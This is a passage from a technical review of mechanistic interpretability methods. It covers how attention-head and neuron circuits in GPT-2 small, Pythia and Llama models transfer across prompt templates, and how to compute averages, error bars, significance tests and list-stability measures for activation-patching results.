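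The same head can receive different signals in different clusters. Name mover 9.9 appears in representative circuits for both name orders, but the signals that reach it at the last word point in roughly opposite directions. On the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at "to", and this match makes 9.9 attend from "to" to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt, the recipient comes first, so 9.9 relies instead on more general signals about parallel structure and repetition.

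A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In a test of whether each description fits its signal's strongest examples better than random text, 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small and 50% passed in Pythia-160M.

The clustering compares circuits by their edges, and two circuits share an edge only if the signal also travels along the same direction. Two prompts could therefore use exactly the same heads and have no edge in common. This matters for estimates of component effects because head 9.9 might have the same patching effect in both name orders, while an intervention on the signal that marks the second item would be much less likely to carry over from one order to the other.

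In mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI circuits also grouped first by name order and then by language, although the model used many of the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The average distance between two languages' circuits rose with the difference in their syntax ($r = 0.83$), but four languages give only six pairs, so this correlation is fragile.

### Components that carry over

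Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found far more reuse. In the original frames, only the giver's name repeats. If GPT-2 small solves IOI by discarding the repeated name, it should fail when both names repeat. To test this, they wrote one version of the prompt that adds "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives something. Another version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times. They measured the logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind.

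| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit | Edges in new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

The full model still favoured the right name, though less strongly. The original circuit did better than the full model, but this is a by-product of the test rather than evidence of generalisation. The test overwrites all paths outside the circuit with average activations. The circuit's only path into the duplicate-token heads starts at the second "John", so overwriting the other paths removes the conflicting signal from the repeated "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then always suppress "John".

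To find out how the full model handles these prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the repeated "Mary". Adding 10 edges to the original 110 gave a circuit that reproduced 77% of the full model's logit difference on the two-"Mary" prompts, and adding 20 gave 78% on the others. Both circuits use the same 26 heads as the original circuit, and its edges make up 92% of the edges in the first and 85% in the second.

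Some of that overlap was inevitable because they built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one. A search from scratch might have dropped some of the 110 edges. But they also measured the effect of every head in the model on the new prompts, which doesn't depend on how they built the circuits. The name movers and S-inhibition heads from the original circuit again had the largest effects, and no other head had a large enough direct effect to count as a new name mover.

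Name order also mattered here. The model did better when "Mary" came first, and head 2.2 attended mostly to whichever name came first. The new prompts all closely resemble the original ones, with an extra sentence or two in the middle. They test whether the components still work when the prompt contains a conflicting repetition, which is a smaller change than moving the deciding word to another part of the sentence.

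Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, studied the same model using learned features instead of whole heads as the unit of analysis. They traced circuits for an ABBA prompt and its BABA counterpart and report that these agree closely with the head-level circuit. They also report subtle differences between the two name orders, which earlier work had treated as one case. These differences fit what Franco and colleagues later found in the signals. The agreement between the feature-level and head-level circuits shows that two methods recover similar structure from similar sentences, but it doesn't show whether the circuit extends to other kinds of sentence.

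The best evidence for transfer comes from subject-verb agreement, the task with the sharpest split in GPT-2 small. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b. They built a circuit of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head (13.7) from 400 prompt pairs that share a single template, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". Ten of the neurons act at the subject and increase the signal for a plural noun. The head carries the signal to the last word, where the other eight neurons adjust the verb.

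They then tested the same 19 components on other sentences. Sufficiency is the share of the total effect that they got by replacing the circuit's activations with those from the partner prompt. Necessity is the share of the preference for the right verb that disappeared when they replaced the activations with averages.

| Prompts | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors (original) | 78% | 83% |
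| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |
| The guard near the doctors often | not given | 42% |

Sufficiency also stayed between 81% and 88% when Yao and colleagues put an adjective before either noun, lengthened the phrase between subject and verb, opened the sentence with a phrase like "At the office", or used new subjects or verbs. Several of these changes move the subject to another position, so the circuit doesn't depend on a fixed position.

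The exception was an adverb before the verb. Without one, swapping the circuit's activations took the average log odds in favour of the original verb form from 3.48 to −2.30, so the model preferred the other form. With "often" before the verb, the log odds fell only from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still preferred the original form. Testing only frames without adverbs would have missed this. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last word may work only when that word ends a noun phrase. The last word is a noun in all their other frames but one, where it is a verb that completes a clause about a noun.

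The template with nothing between subject and verb was a milder exception. When the replacement activations came from prompts like "The guard", sufficiency on the other templates was only 53% to 59%, compared with at least 72% when they came from any other template. In "The guard", the deciding noun is also the last word, as it is in several of the frames that Wu and colleagues used. The two studies may therefore have found the same limit, although in Pythia-1b it reduces the circuit's effect without eliminating it.

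### From different circuits to no task circuit

Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can take countless templates and different templates use different circuits. There is good evidence from small models that circuits differ between templates, but a conclusion this strong needs more support.

A model could handle an unlimited number of templates with a limited number of circuits. In GPT-2 small, the 30 agreement templates fell into only two groups. If further templates also fell into those groups, two circuits and a rule for which one applies would describe how the model handles agreement. Such a description would be impossible if each new kind of sentence added another group. Thirty templates are too few to tell which is true, but researchers could test this directly by counting the groups as they add templates.

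Overlap also depends on the researcher's cutoff for including components. Suppose five heads have nearly the same effects on two templates.

| Template | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D | Head E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

At a threshold of 0.7 or 0.4, the two lists are identical, so the Jaccard index is 1. At 0.5, they share three of the five heads that appear in either list and the index is 0.6, though no head's effect differs by more than 0.04 between the templates. Real models have many edges with similar small scores, so a large circuit can contain many such borderline cases. A threshold can't easily turn closely matching effects into the near-zero overlap between the two agreement groups, but it could account for part of the moderate differences in the code models. Comparing the effects themselves,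 for example with a scatter plot of one template against the other, avoids the problem.

How similar two circuits look also depends on the unit of analysis. Nainani and colleagues compared 26 heads and about a hundred edges, Wu and colleagues compared hundreds or thousands of edges, and Franco and colleagues also compared the directions that signals take. Each finer description gives two circuits more ways to differ. Two prompts could share all their heads, most of their edges and few of their signals without contradiction.

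Comparing lists of the most important edges also measures something different from a transfer test. Yao and colleagues show that 19 components from one template control agreement on several others. They don't show that a new search on each template would return the same 19, and they say their circuit is incomplete because another head, 15.2, also carries some of the signal. The model could have a shared core of components, with additions for each template. The core would then transfer well, but the full lists would overlap only partly.

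Finally, testing across templates requires deciding which prompts belong to one task. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a task as a set of prompts that a person could solve with one algorithm, and they regard a model that needs several circuits for it as less than optimally intelligent. But the last word is enough to solve "The teachers that the parent" and not "The teacher from the cities", so a model might reasonably handle them as separate problems. The meaning of "template" also varies. For greater-than, Wu and colleagues list one frame, and their templates for that task appear to differ only in the decade of the starting year.

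They also propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, which would help predict where an intervention will work. But every task would then have a single circuit by definition, and the task's boundaries would depend on the selection threshold. The claim that a circuit explains IOI can be refuted only if the researcher decides what counts as IOI before looking at the circuits.

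Despite these objections, an effect on one template is still weak evidence about a template with a different structure, and an average over several templates may describe none of them. Components that matter across a whole task could still exist, and some agreement components in Pythia-1b come close to this.

### Holding out whole templates

To test whether an effect holds on other templates, a researcher has to split the prompts by template. A random split puts the same templates on both sides, so only the names are new. The researcher finds the important components on some templates, fixes the list of components, the metric and the expected sign of each effect, and then measures the effects on the remaining templates. With few templates, the researcher can leave out one at a time and repeat the search on the others.

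The held-out frames should break regularities that the original frames share. For the IOI set, they could include the following.

| Regularity | Frame that breaks it |
|---|---|
| "And" joins the names | John met Mary at the store. John gave a bag to |
| The names come near the start | After a long morning of rain, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bag to |
| The recipient comes second | Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bag to |
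| Only the giver's name repeats | John and Mary went to the store. Mary was happy. John gave a bag to |
| The last word is "to" | John and Mary went to the store. John handed |

The third row applies only if the search used BABA prompts alone. Before interpreting component effects, the researcher should check that the model still prefers the right answer on each frame and report the total effect there, because a component can't contribute to a behaviour that the model no longer shows. Dividing a component's effect by the total effect can also mislead, because the total differs between prompt sets. If the corrupted prompt gives the two names equal scores, a raw effect of 0.6 is 17% of the total on the original prompts of Nainani and colleagues and 49% on those with three mentions of "Mary". The report should therefore include the raw effects.

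The results need a separate row or point for each template. If template $t$ supplies a share $w_t$ of the prompts and $D_t$ is the distribution of prompt pairs from that template, the overall effect is

$$E_m(c;\,D)=\sum_t w_t\,E_m(c;\,D_t)$$

A head's average effect across templates depends on which templates the researcher writes and how often they use each one. A head with an effect of 2 on ten templates and −1 on five has an average effect of 1, and so does a head with an effect of 1 on all fifteen, but only the second result supports a claim about the task in general. Any standard error on the average should account for the similarity between prompts from the same template.

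Natural text can test an effect in ways that hand-written templates cannot. Yao and colleagues took 80 sentences from Wikipedia, half with singular and half with plural subjects, and wrote a counterpart to each by switching the subject between singular and plural. They had to choose sentences whose subject noun and verb are single tokens, and they changed past-tense verbs to the present. The sentences are therefore not a random sample of English, but they include long and irregular subjects such as "The amount of water in a toilet or sink".

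A study that compares lists of components should report the overlap between templates alongside two reference values, all at the same circuit size: the overlap between different prompts from the same template, and the overlap with an unrelated task. Suppose the circuits from two samples of one IOI template have a Jaccard index of 0.60, and the circuits for IOI and for closing brackets have an index of 0.30. If the circuits for two IOI templates have an index of 0.35, they share little beyond what the model uses for both tasks. If the index is 0.55, changing the template makes hardly more difference than changing the names.

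## Averaging effects over prompts and attaching an error bar

After fixing the metric, the contrast and the templates, a researcher who patches one head on 500 prompt pairs gets 500 effects. Papers usually report one number for that head. That number depends on which prompts the researcher keeps, how they average the effects and what they divide by. Without an interval, readers can't tell how much it would change on new prompts.

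### Mean, median and cancellation

The mean is the usual summary, and it estimates the population effect directly. The mean difference between two heads' effects also equals the difference between their means, which isn't true of medians.

The median is the effect on the middle prompt when prompts are ranked by effect. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference on one prompt in five and does nothing on the rest. Its median effect is 0, the same as for a head that does nothing on any prompt. Its mean effect is 1, a moderate effect that doesn't occur on any prompt. The standard deviation of 2 is a sign that the mean doesn't describe a typical prompt.

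Effects of opposite sign cancel in the mean, so on an even mixture of name orders, the head that copies the word after "and" has a mean effect of zero, the same as a head that does nothing. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but it gives a score of 0.3 both to a head that always adds 0.3 and to one that moves the output by 0.3 in a random direction. Reporting the signed mean with the standard deviation distinguishes the two heads in each of these comparisons. If the sign depends on a known property of the prompt, such as name order, it is better to report a separate mean for each order.

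Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B continues patterns of random tokens such as ABA and ABB. They patched each attention head, averaged the change in logit difference over 20 prompts, and set negative scores to zero in their plots. They were looking for heads that shift the answer in a predicted direction, so they needed the positive scores. But in the plots, a head that shifts the answer the opposite way looks the same as one that has no effect.

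Clipping negative effects to 0 before averaging also biases the estimate upward. If a head's effects are normally distributed across prompts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the clipped effects average about 0.40, and adding more prompts doesn't correct this.

### Keeping only the prompts the model gets right

Yang and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. This is common and often sensible, since a wrong answer may not involve the behaviour under study. But it changes the population. If the model answers a share $a$ of the prompts correctly, the effect over all prompts is

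$$E[e] \;=\; a\,E[e \mid \text{right}] \;+\; (1-a)\,E[e \mid \text{wrong}]$$

and the filtered average estimates only $E[e \mid \text{right}]$. Llama3-70B got 95% of the pattern problems right, so the two are probably close. Even a head with a mean effect of 1 on the right answers and −1 on the wrong ones would have an overall effect of 0.9.

When a model is less accurate, keeping only the prompts it answers correctly can change the mix of prompts. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested GPT-J on questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?". It answered 83% of the multiplication questions correctly but only 41% of the division questions. If a set had equal numbers of all four operations, this filter would reduce division from 25% of the prompts to 15%. A head that matters mostly for division would then appear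 less important, even though its effect on each question hadn't changed.

The filter also selects on an outcome that the heads help produce. A model tends to get a prompt right when its helpful heads contribute a lot and its negative heads contribute little, so keeping only those prompts tends to overstate the effects of helpful heads and understate those of negative heads. Reporting the share of discarded prompts and the average before filtering shows how large this bias could be.

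### Dividing by the total effect

With several prompts, researchers can divide a component's effect by the total effect before or after averaging.

| Prompt | Component effect | Total effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.00 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 2.37 | 1.18 |

The ratio of the means is 0.31, so the component accounts for about a third of the average total effect. The mean of the ratios is 1.18, which would suggest that the component restores more than the whole behaviour. The third prompt causes the gap between the two figures, although the corruption hardly changed the output on that prompt and the component's effect was the smallest of the three.

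The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the per-prompt ratios. Writing $T_i$ for the total effect on prompt $i$,

$$\frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i T_i} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j}\cdot\frac{e_i}{T_i}$$

The third prompt gets 1.4% of the weight in the ratio of means, compared with a third in the mean of ratios. If its total effect changed slightly, from 0.1 to −0.1, the mean of ratios would move from 1.18 to −0.82, but the ratio of means would move only from 0.31 to 0.32.

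A larger sample may not fix this. If total effects can fall anywhere around zero, the mean ratio usually has no finite expected value, so it keeps jumping as the researcher adds prompts. The median ratio, 0.30 in the example, is much steadier. Discarding prompts with a small total effect also helps, but it restricts the population again, so the researcher should set the cutoff before looking at the component effects.

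Wu and colleagues found the same problem in real data. Most of the circuits they found in GPT-2 small for single agreement prompts like "The teachers from the cities" had low unfaithfulness (the distance between 1 and the share of the total effect that a circuit reproduces), but one reached 20. For that prompt, the value was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 when they allowed more edges.

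These extreme values usually came with a total effect near zero. Unfaithfulness is the gap between the circuit's score and the full model's, divided by the total effect, so a gap of 0.05 gives an unfaithfulness of 0.1 if the total effect is 0.5, and 20 if it is 0.0025. Wu and colleagues found that the gap itself tended to be smaller on prompts with small total effects. Both trends held across templates for three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

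The small divisor is only part of the explanation. On prompts with small total effects, the importance scores were also spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of them. The circuits were therefore somewhat worse in relative terms on these prompts, but far less so than a score of 20 suggests.

Wu and colleagues recommend summing the effects over prompts before dividing, partly because circuit searches already average each edge's score over prompts and so target the summed behaviour. But errors in opposite directions then cancel. If a circuit overshoots the model's score by 1 on one prompt and falls short by 1 on another, the summed error is zero and the circuit looks perfect. Anyone reporting this ratio should therefore also give the typical size of the error on single prompts.

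### Ratios of probabilities

Small divisors also appear in metrics that never mention a total effect. Vig and colleagues used the proportional change in the he-to-she ratio, so replacing "nurse" with "man" gave a score of

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \;\approx\; 92.6$$

If the model had given "he" a probability of 1% instead of 3.1% after "The nurse said that", the same calculation would give about 290, so a difference of about 2 percentage points in the baseline would triple the effect.

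The logarithm of the he-to-she ratio is the logit difference between the two pronouns. The measure therefore equals $e^{d}-1$, where $d$ is the change in logit difference, about 4.5 in this example. Averaging the measure over sentences gives most of the weight to the sentences with the largest changes, because it averages exponentials. If a second sentence had a change of 2 logits, it would score 6.4, and the average of the two scores would be about 50. Averaging the logit changes first and then converting would give about 25.

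Stolfo and colleagues used a similar measure, whose first term caused the sharp peaks that Zhang and Nanda traced to a tiny divisor. They took two questions with different answers, $r$ and $r'$, and patched an activation from the first question into the run on the second. With $P$ for probabilities before the patch and $P^*$ for those after it, the effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r)-P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')-P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

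When the patch works as expected, the divisor in each term is the smaller of the two probabilities, so both terms can grow without limit. Suppose the patch halves the probability of $r'$ on two prompts, and raises the probability of $r$ from 0.05 to 0.10 on the first and from 0.001 to 0.05 on the second. The effects are 1 and 25, although the probability of $r$ rises by about 5 percentage points on both prompts.

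To limit the influence of large values when comparing parts of the model, they summed $\log(\text{effect}+1)$ over layers and positions. By this measure, the later MLP layers at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLP layers in GPT-J. The share fell to 4.4% when the two questions had the same answer, which supports their view that these layers produce the result. But if the logarithm comes after averaging over prompts, one extreme prompt can still dominate a layer's score.

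As a check, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the ratios with differences in log-probability, summed over the two answers. This sum equals the change in the logit difference between $r$ and $r'$, which is 1.4 and 4.6 for the two prompts above. In GPT-J, both measures identified the same layers and positions, so the main finding doesn't seem to come from the use of ratios. The sizes of the effects, however, depend heavily on the formula.

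### The standard error

Patching the same prompt pair twice gives the same result, unless the corruption uses random noise. The uncertainty in the mean therefore comes from which prompts the researcher happened to draw. Suppose the $n$ pairs are independent draws from a population in which the effect has variance $\sigma^2$. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. Estimating $\sigma$ by the standard deviation $s$ of the column gives the standard error of the mean:

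$$\text{SE} \;=\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a head with a mean effect of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.75 over 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.034. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 1.43 to 1.57. The standard error is 2.2% of the mean, which is the coefficient of variation (0.75/1.5 = 0.5) divided by $\sqrt{500}$.

The standard deviation measures how much the effect varies between prompts, and it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The standard error measures how precisely the researcher knows the mean. A researcher who reports "1.5 ± 0.75" has to specify which of the two the 0.75 is.

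The standard error of a ratio of means needs a slightly different calculation, because the numerator and denominator vary together. With $R$ for the ratio, the researcher computes the leftover $e_i - R\,T_i$ for each prompt, takes the standard error of the leftovers, and divides it by the mean total effect. In the three-prompt example, this gives 0.06, compared with 0.91 for the mean of ratios. Three prompts are far too few for a reliable confidence interval, but the difference shows how much noise the small divisor adds to the mean of ratios.

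### Comparing two components on the same prompts

Researchers often want to know whether one head matters more than another. If they measured both on the same prompts, they should subtract the effects prompt by prompt and compute the standard error of the differences. With standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $r_{AB}$ between the two heads' effects, the variance of the mean difference is

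$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\,r_{AB}\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

Suppose heads A and B have mean effects of 1.5 and 1.4 over the same 200 prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.75. If their effects have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, the difference of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.024 and a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.15. That interval excludes zero, even though the heads' separate intervals, 1.40 to 1.60 and 1.30 to 1.50, overlap.

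Correlations between heads are often positive, because many heads have more to restore on a prompt with a large total effect. They can also be negative, for example if one head takes over when another is inactive, and the paired interval is then wider than the one that treats the heads as unrelated. Calculating the paired interval requires the per-prompt effects, so other researchers can't do it if a paper releases only the averages.

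### Bootstrap intervals

For a median or a ratio, researchers often use a bootstrap instead of the formula. They draw 500 prompts at random from the original 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. They recompute the summary on this new set and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The bootstrap reuses the saved effects, so it requires no further model runs. For a ratio of means, each draw has to keep a prompt's component effect and total effect together.

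The bootstrap resamples only the prompts already in the sample. Suppose a head has a large effect on 1 prompt in 200 and none on the others. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 61% chance of missing every prompt on which the head has an effect. The bootstrap interval would then run from 0 to 0, wrongly suggesting that there is no uncertainty in the estimate.

An error bar also needs enough independent units. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, tested how Llama and Qwen models work out a word from its description after a few examples. They ran each condition five times with different examples in the prompt, and computed 95% intervals from 10,000 bootstrap resamples across the five runs. If they resampled the runs themselves, only 126 different samples are possible, so most of the 10,000 are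 repeats. Resampling five values typically gives a 95% interval about 63% as wide as the standard small-sample interval, which uses the t-distribution.

### Prompts from the same template

The standard error formula assumes that each prompt provides independent information. If a head responds strongly to the wording or layout of one template, its effect will be above average on all the prompts from that template, so additional prompts from it add little information.

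A simple model splits each effect into the overall mean $\mu$, a shift $u_t$ shared by all prompts from template $t$, and a remainder that varies from prompt to prompt:

$$e_{ti} \;=\; \mu + u_t + \varepsilon_{ti}$$

The within-template correlation $\rho$ is the variance of $u_t$ divided by the total variance $\sigma^2$. With $m$ prompts from each template, averaging reduces the remainder's variance by the number of prompts, but reduces the shared part only by the number of templates. Adding the two parts gives

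$$\text{Var}(\bar e) \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[\,1+(m-1)\rho\,\big]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. For 500 prompts in 10 templates and an assumed correlation of 0.3, it is $1+49\times 0.3 = 15.7$. The 500 prompts then give about as much precision as 32 independent ones, and the relative standard error rises from 2.2% to 8.9%. The interval for the head with a mean effect of 1.5 widens from 1.43–1.57 to 1.24–1.76.

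| Templates | Prompts per template | Effective sample size | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 32 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 500 | 33 | 8.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 135 | 4.3% |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2% |

Multiplying the number of prompts per template by ten barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by $\rho$, which is 33 here. Spreading the same 500 prompts over 50 templates halves the error. The value $\rho = 0.3$ is only an illustration, and the real correlation will differ between heads. Stolfo and colleagues used six templates with 50 pairs each for every operation. At the same assumed correlation, each set of 300 pairs would have an effective sample size of about 19.

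If the templates supply equal numbers of prompts, the researcher can get the right interval without estimating $\rho$ by averaging the effects within each template and treating these averages as the data. The standard error is the standard deviation of the template averages divided by the square root of the number of templates. With so few averages, the multiplier should be 2.26 for ten templates and 2.57 for six, rather than 1.96. A bootstrap should redraw whole templates with all their prompts, though with ten templates its interval will still be about a fifth too narrow.

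Other kinds of overlap need the same treatment. Zhang and Nanda used each of their factual prompts once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, so the two effects from each pair should be grouped. Two prompts with the same names and objects but different name orders also form a natural group.

Whether to count the variation between templates depends on the claim. If the claim covers only the ten templates in the study, they aren't a sample, and only the variation within them is sampling error. The relative standard error in the example is then $0.5\sqrt{0.7}/\sqrt{500}$, or 1.9%. If the claim is about templates in general, it is 8.9%. A paper can report either figure, as long as its conclusion is about the same set of templates.

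Even the larger figure is valid only if the ten templates resemble random draws from the wider population. Researchers usually write templates by hand, often as variations on one sentence. All 15 original IOI frames join the two names with "and", so a standard error calculated from them can't account for frames without "and". Agreement templates in GPT-2 small fell into two groups with almost no circuit edges in common, so a set drawn from one group could give a narrow interval far from the other group's value.

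### Outliers among heads and effects different from zero

The standard deviation in Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold measures how much effects vary between heads, not how precisely each head's effect is estimated. So measuring the same heads on 50,000 prompts instead of 500 wouldn't make it shrink towards zero.

The two questions can have opposite answers. A head with an effect of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.001 almost certainly has a nonzero effect, but it will fall well inside the threshold if a few heads have effects near 1. One unusual prompt may push a head measured on 20 prompts past the threshold. And if the true effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads followed a bell curve, six or seven would lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, even with perfect measurement. The rule is a reasonable way to choose which heads to study first, but it isn't a significance test.

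Testing each head separately against zero also produces false positives. At the 5% level, each head with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing significant. If none of the 144 heads has an effect, about 7 will still appear significant. In Llama3-70B, which has 5,120 heads, about 256 would.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. To count as significant, an effect must then be at least 3.6 standard errors from zero for 144 heads, or 4.4 for 5,120 heads, instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false positive (the family-wise error rate) at or below 5%. The correction is stricter than necessary when the heads' effects are strongly correlated, because false positives then tend to occur together.

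### The sign-flip permutation test

Xu and colleagues controlled the family-wise error rate with a permutation test, which builds its threshold from the data. They measured each head's denoising effect on the log-probability of the correct word. The idea behind the test is that if a head has no real effect, its positive and negative values arise by chance, so reversing their signs should make no difference. The procedure has four steps:

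1. Multiply each measured effect by +1 or −1, chosen at random.
2. Find the largest effect of any head after the flips, and record it.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, which gives 5,000 maxima.
4. Take the value that only 5% of the maxima exceed, and call a head significant if its real effect is above it.

Using the maximum limits false positives from testing many heads. At least one head passes the threshold only if the largest effect does, and the threshold is set so that this happens about 5% of the time when no head matters, whether there are 144 heads or 5,120.

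Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they drew a sign for each prompt, each run or each head. They can't have drawn one sign per head, because the head with the largest effect would keep its sign half the time, so at least half of the maxima would equal that effect. The threshold would then be the largest effect, which no head could exceed, but they found many significant heads.

The usual version draws one sign per prompt and applies it to every head before averaging. This preserves the correlations between heads, which is the test's advantage over Bonferroni. The following example has two heads and five prompts.

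| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Head B | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Five prompts allow 32 combinations of signs. Head A reaches a mean of 1.0 in only one of them, the original. Head B has a mean of 1.2 when the flips make all its effects positive, and 1.0 when they make all but the third positive. The maximum is therefore at least 1.0 in 3 of the 32 combinations, or 9.4%. Head A's effects are consistent, but its mean isn't significant at the 5% level because head B's erratic effects raise the threshold.

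Dividing each head's mean by its standard error before taking the maximum solves this. Head A's value is then 14 and head B's never exceeds 5, so only the original combination, 1 in 32 (3.1%), reaches 14, and head A passes.

The test makes two assumptions that patching data can violate. The first is that, without a real effect, $+e$ and $-e$ are equally likely on each prompt. This can fail for probability when the corrupted value is near zero, since probability can then rise much further than it can fall. It fails for KL divergence under noising, which is never negative. The second assumption is that the units receiving the signs are independent. With templated prompts, the researcher should therefore draw one sign per template. A p-value below 5% then requires at least five templates, because four allow only 16 sign combinations, making the smallest possible p-value 1/16, or 6.25%.

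Xu and colleagues looked only for positive effects, which suited their interest in heads that help with the task. To find negative components as well, a researcher can instead record the largest absolute value in each repetition.

A statistically significant effect can still be tiny. Few heads have an effect of exactly zero on any population of prompts, so with enough prompts nearly all of them would pass a significance test. The confidence interval is more informative than the test because it shows whether the effect could be large enough to matter.

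Selecting heads for their high estimates also biases those estimates upward. If none of 144 heads has an effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the largest estimate will typically be about 0.26. Measuring the selected heads again on new prompts removes this bias. Yang and colleagues did something close to this when they ranked heads on 20 prompts and then disabled the top ones on 20 different prompts. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, while disabling the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only once they had disabled almost all the heads. Their ranking therefore can't be mostly noise, although 20 prompts are too few to establish the exact order of the heads.

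## How much the list of important components changes under resampling

A confidence interval describes one component's effect, but most papers conclude with a list of the heads or edges that matter. To make the list, researchers rank components by their estimated effects and keep those above a cut-off. A small error in one estimate can determine whether a component makes the list.

### Components near the cut-off

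Suppose the cut-off for the list is 0.50 and each head's estimated effect has a standard error of 0.02. A head with a true effect of exactly 0.50 will nearly always get an estimate between 0.46 and 0.54. That is precise enough for most purposes, but the head will make the list in only half of all samples. The table assumes normally distributed errors.

| True effect | Chance of making the list | Chance that two samples disagree |
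|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.48 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.52 | 84% | 27% |
| 0.54 | 98% | 4% |

More prompts shrink the standard error, so fewer heads fall in the uncertain range. How much the whole list changes depends on how many components crowd around the cut-off. If their effects are a distance $g$ apart and their errors are independent, adding up the chances gives the expected number of components on one list but missing from the other:

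$$\frac{\text{SE}}{g\sqrt{\pi}} \;\approx\; 0.56\,\frac{\text{SE}}{g}$$

When the standard error is 0.02 and the gaps between successive estimates are 0.01, about one component drops off the list under resampling. When the gaps are 0.002, five or six do, even though the estimates are equally precise.

### Working out the Jaccard index

Two lists of 20 heads that share 15 contain 25 different heads between them, 15 on both lists and 5 on each list alone. Their Jaccard index is 15/25 = 0.60, which sounds worse than "three quarters of each list is the same". For two lists of length $k$ that share $s$ components, the index is

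$$J = \frac{s}{2k-s}$$

Two random lists of $k$ components, each drawn from the same $N$, share $k^2/N$ components on average. Two lists of 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would share about 2.8 heads, for a Jaccard index of about 0.07. Two lists of 20 of its 32,491 edges would share about 0.012 edges, for an index of about 0.0003. An index of 0.60 is therefore about 8 times the chance level for heads and almost 2,000 times the chance level for edges.

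Such multiples are hard to compare across tasks. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives a median index of 0.53 between random seeds on IOI and 0.76 on the Python documentation task. The IOI index is lower but is 205 times its chance level, while the documentation index is only 45 times its own. Dividing gives chance levels of roughly 0.003 for IOI and 0.017 for documentation, which suggests that the IOI circuits took up a smaller share of the model's edges.

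The index also falls when lists differ in length. A list of 10 that lies entirely inside a list of 20 scores 0.50. Containment, the share of the shorter list that also appears on the longer one, is 1 in that case. The IOI circuits in *Circuit Condensation* had a median containment of 0.93, which means that much of their instability came from differences in length rather than content.

Ties can push the index up instead, because a fixed tie-breaking rule, such as "lowest head number first", can put the same heads in both lists whether or not they matter. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares the top ten attention heads in a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights removed. Many heads had exactly the same score. The index was 0.666 with a fixed tie-breaking rule and about 0.03 with ties broken at random.

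### The study by Méloux and colleagues

Méloux and colleagues (first posted October 2025, published at ICML 2026) measured how much circuits change with the data. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using three tasks: IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. They scored edges with Hanna and colleagues' blended-prompt method.

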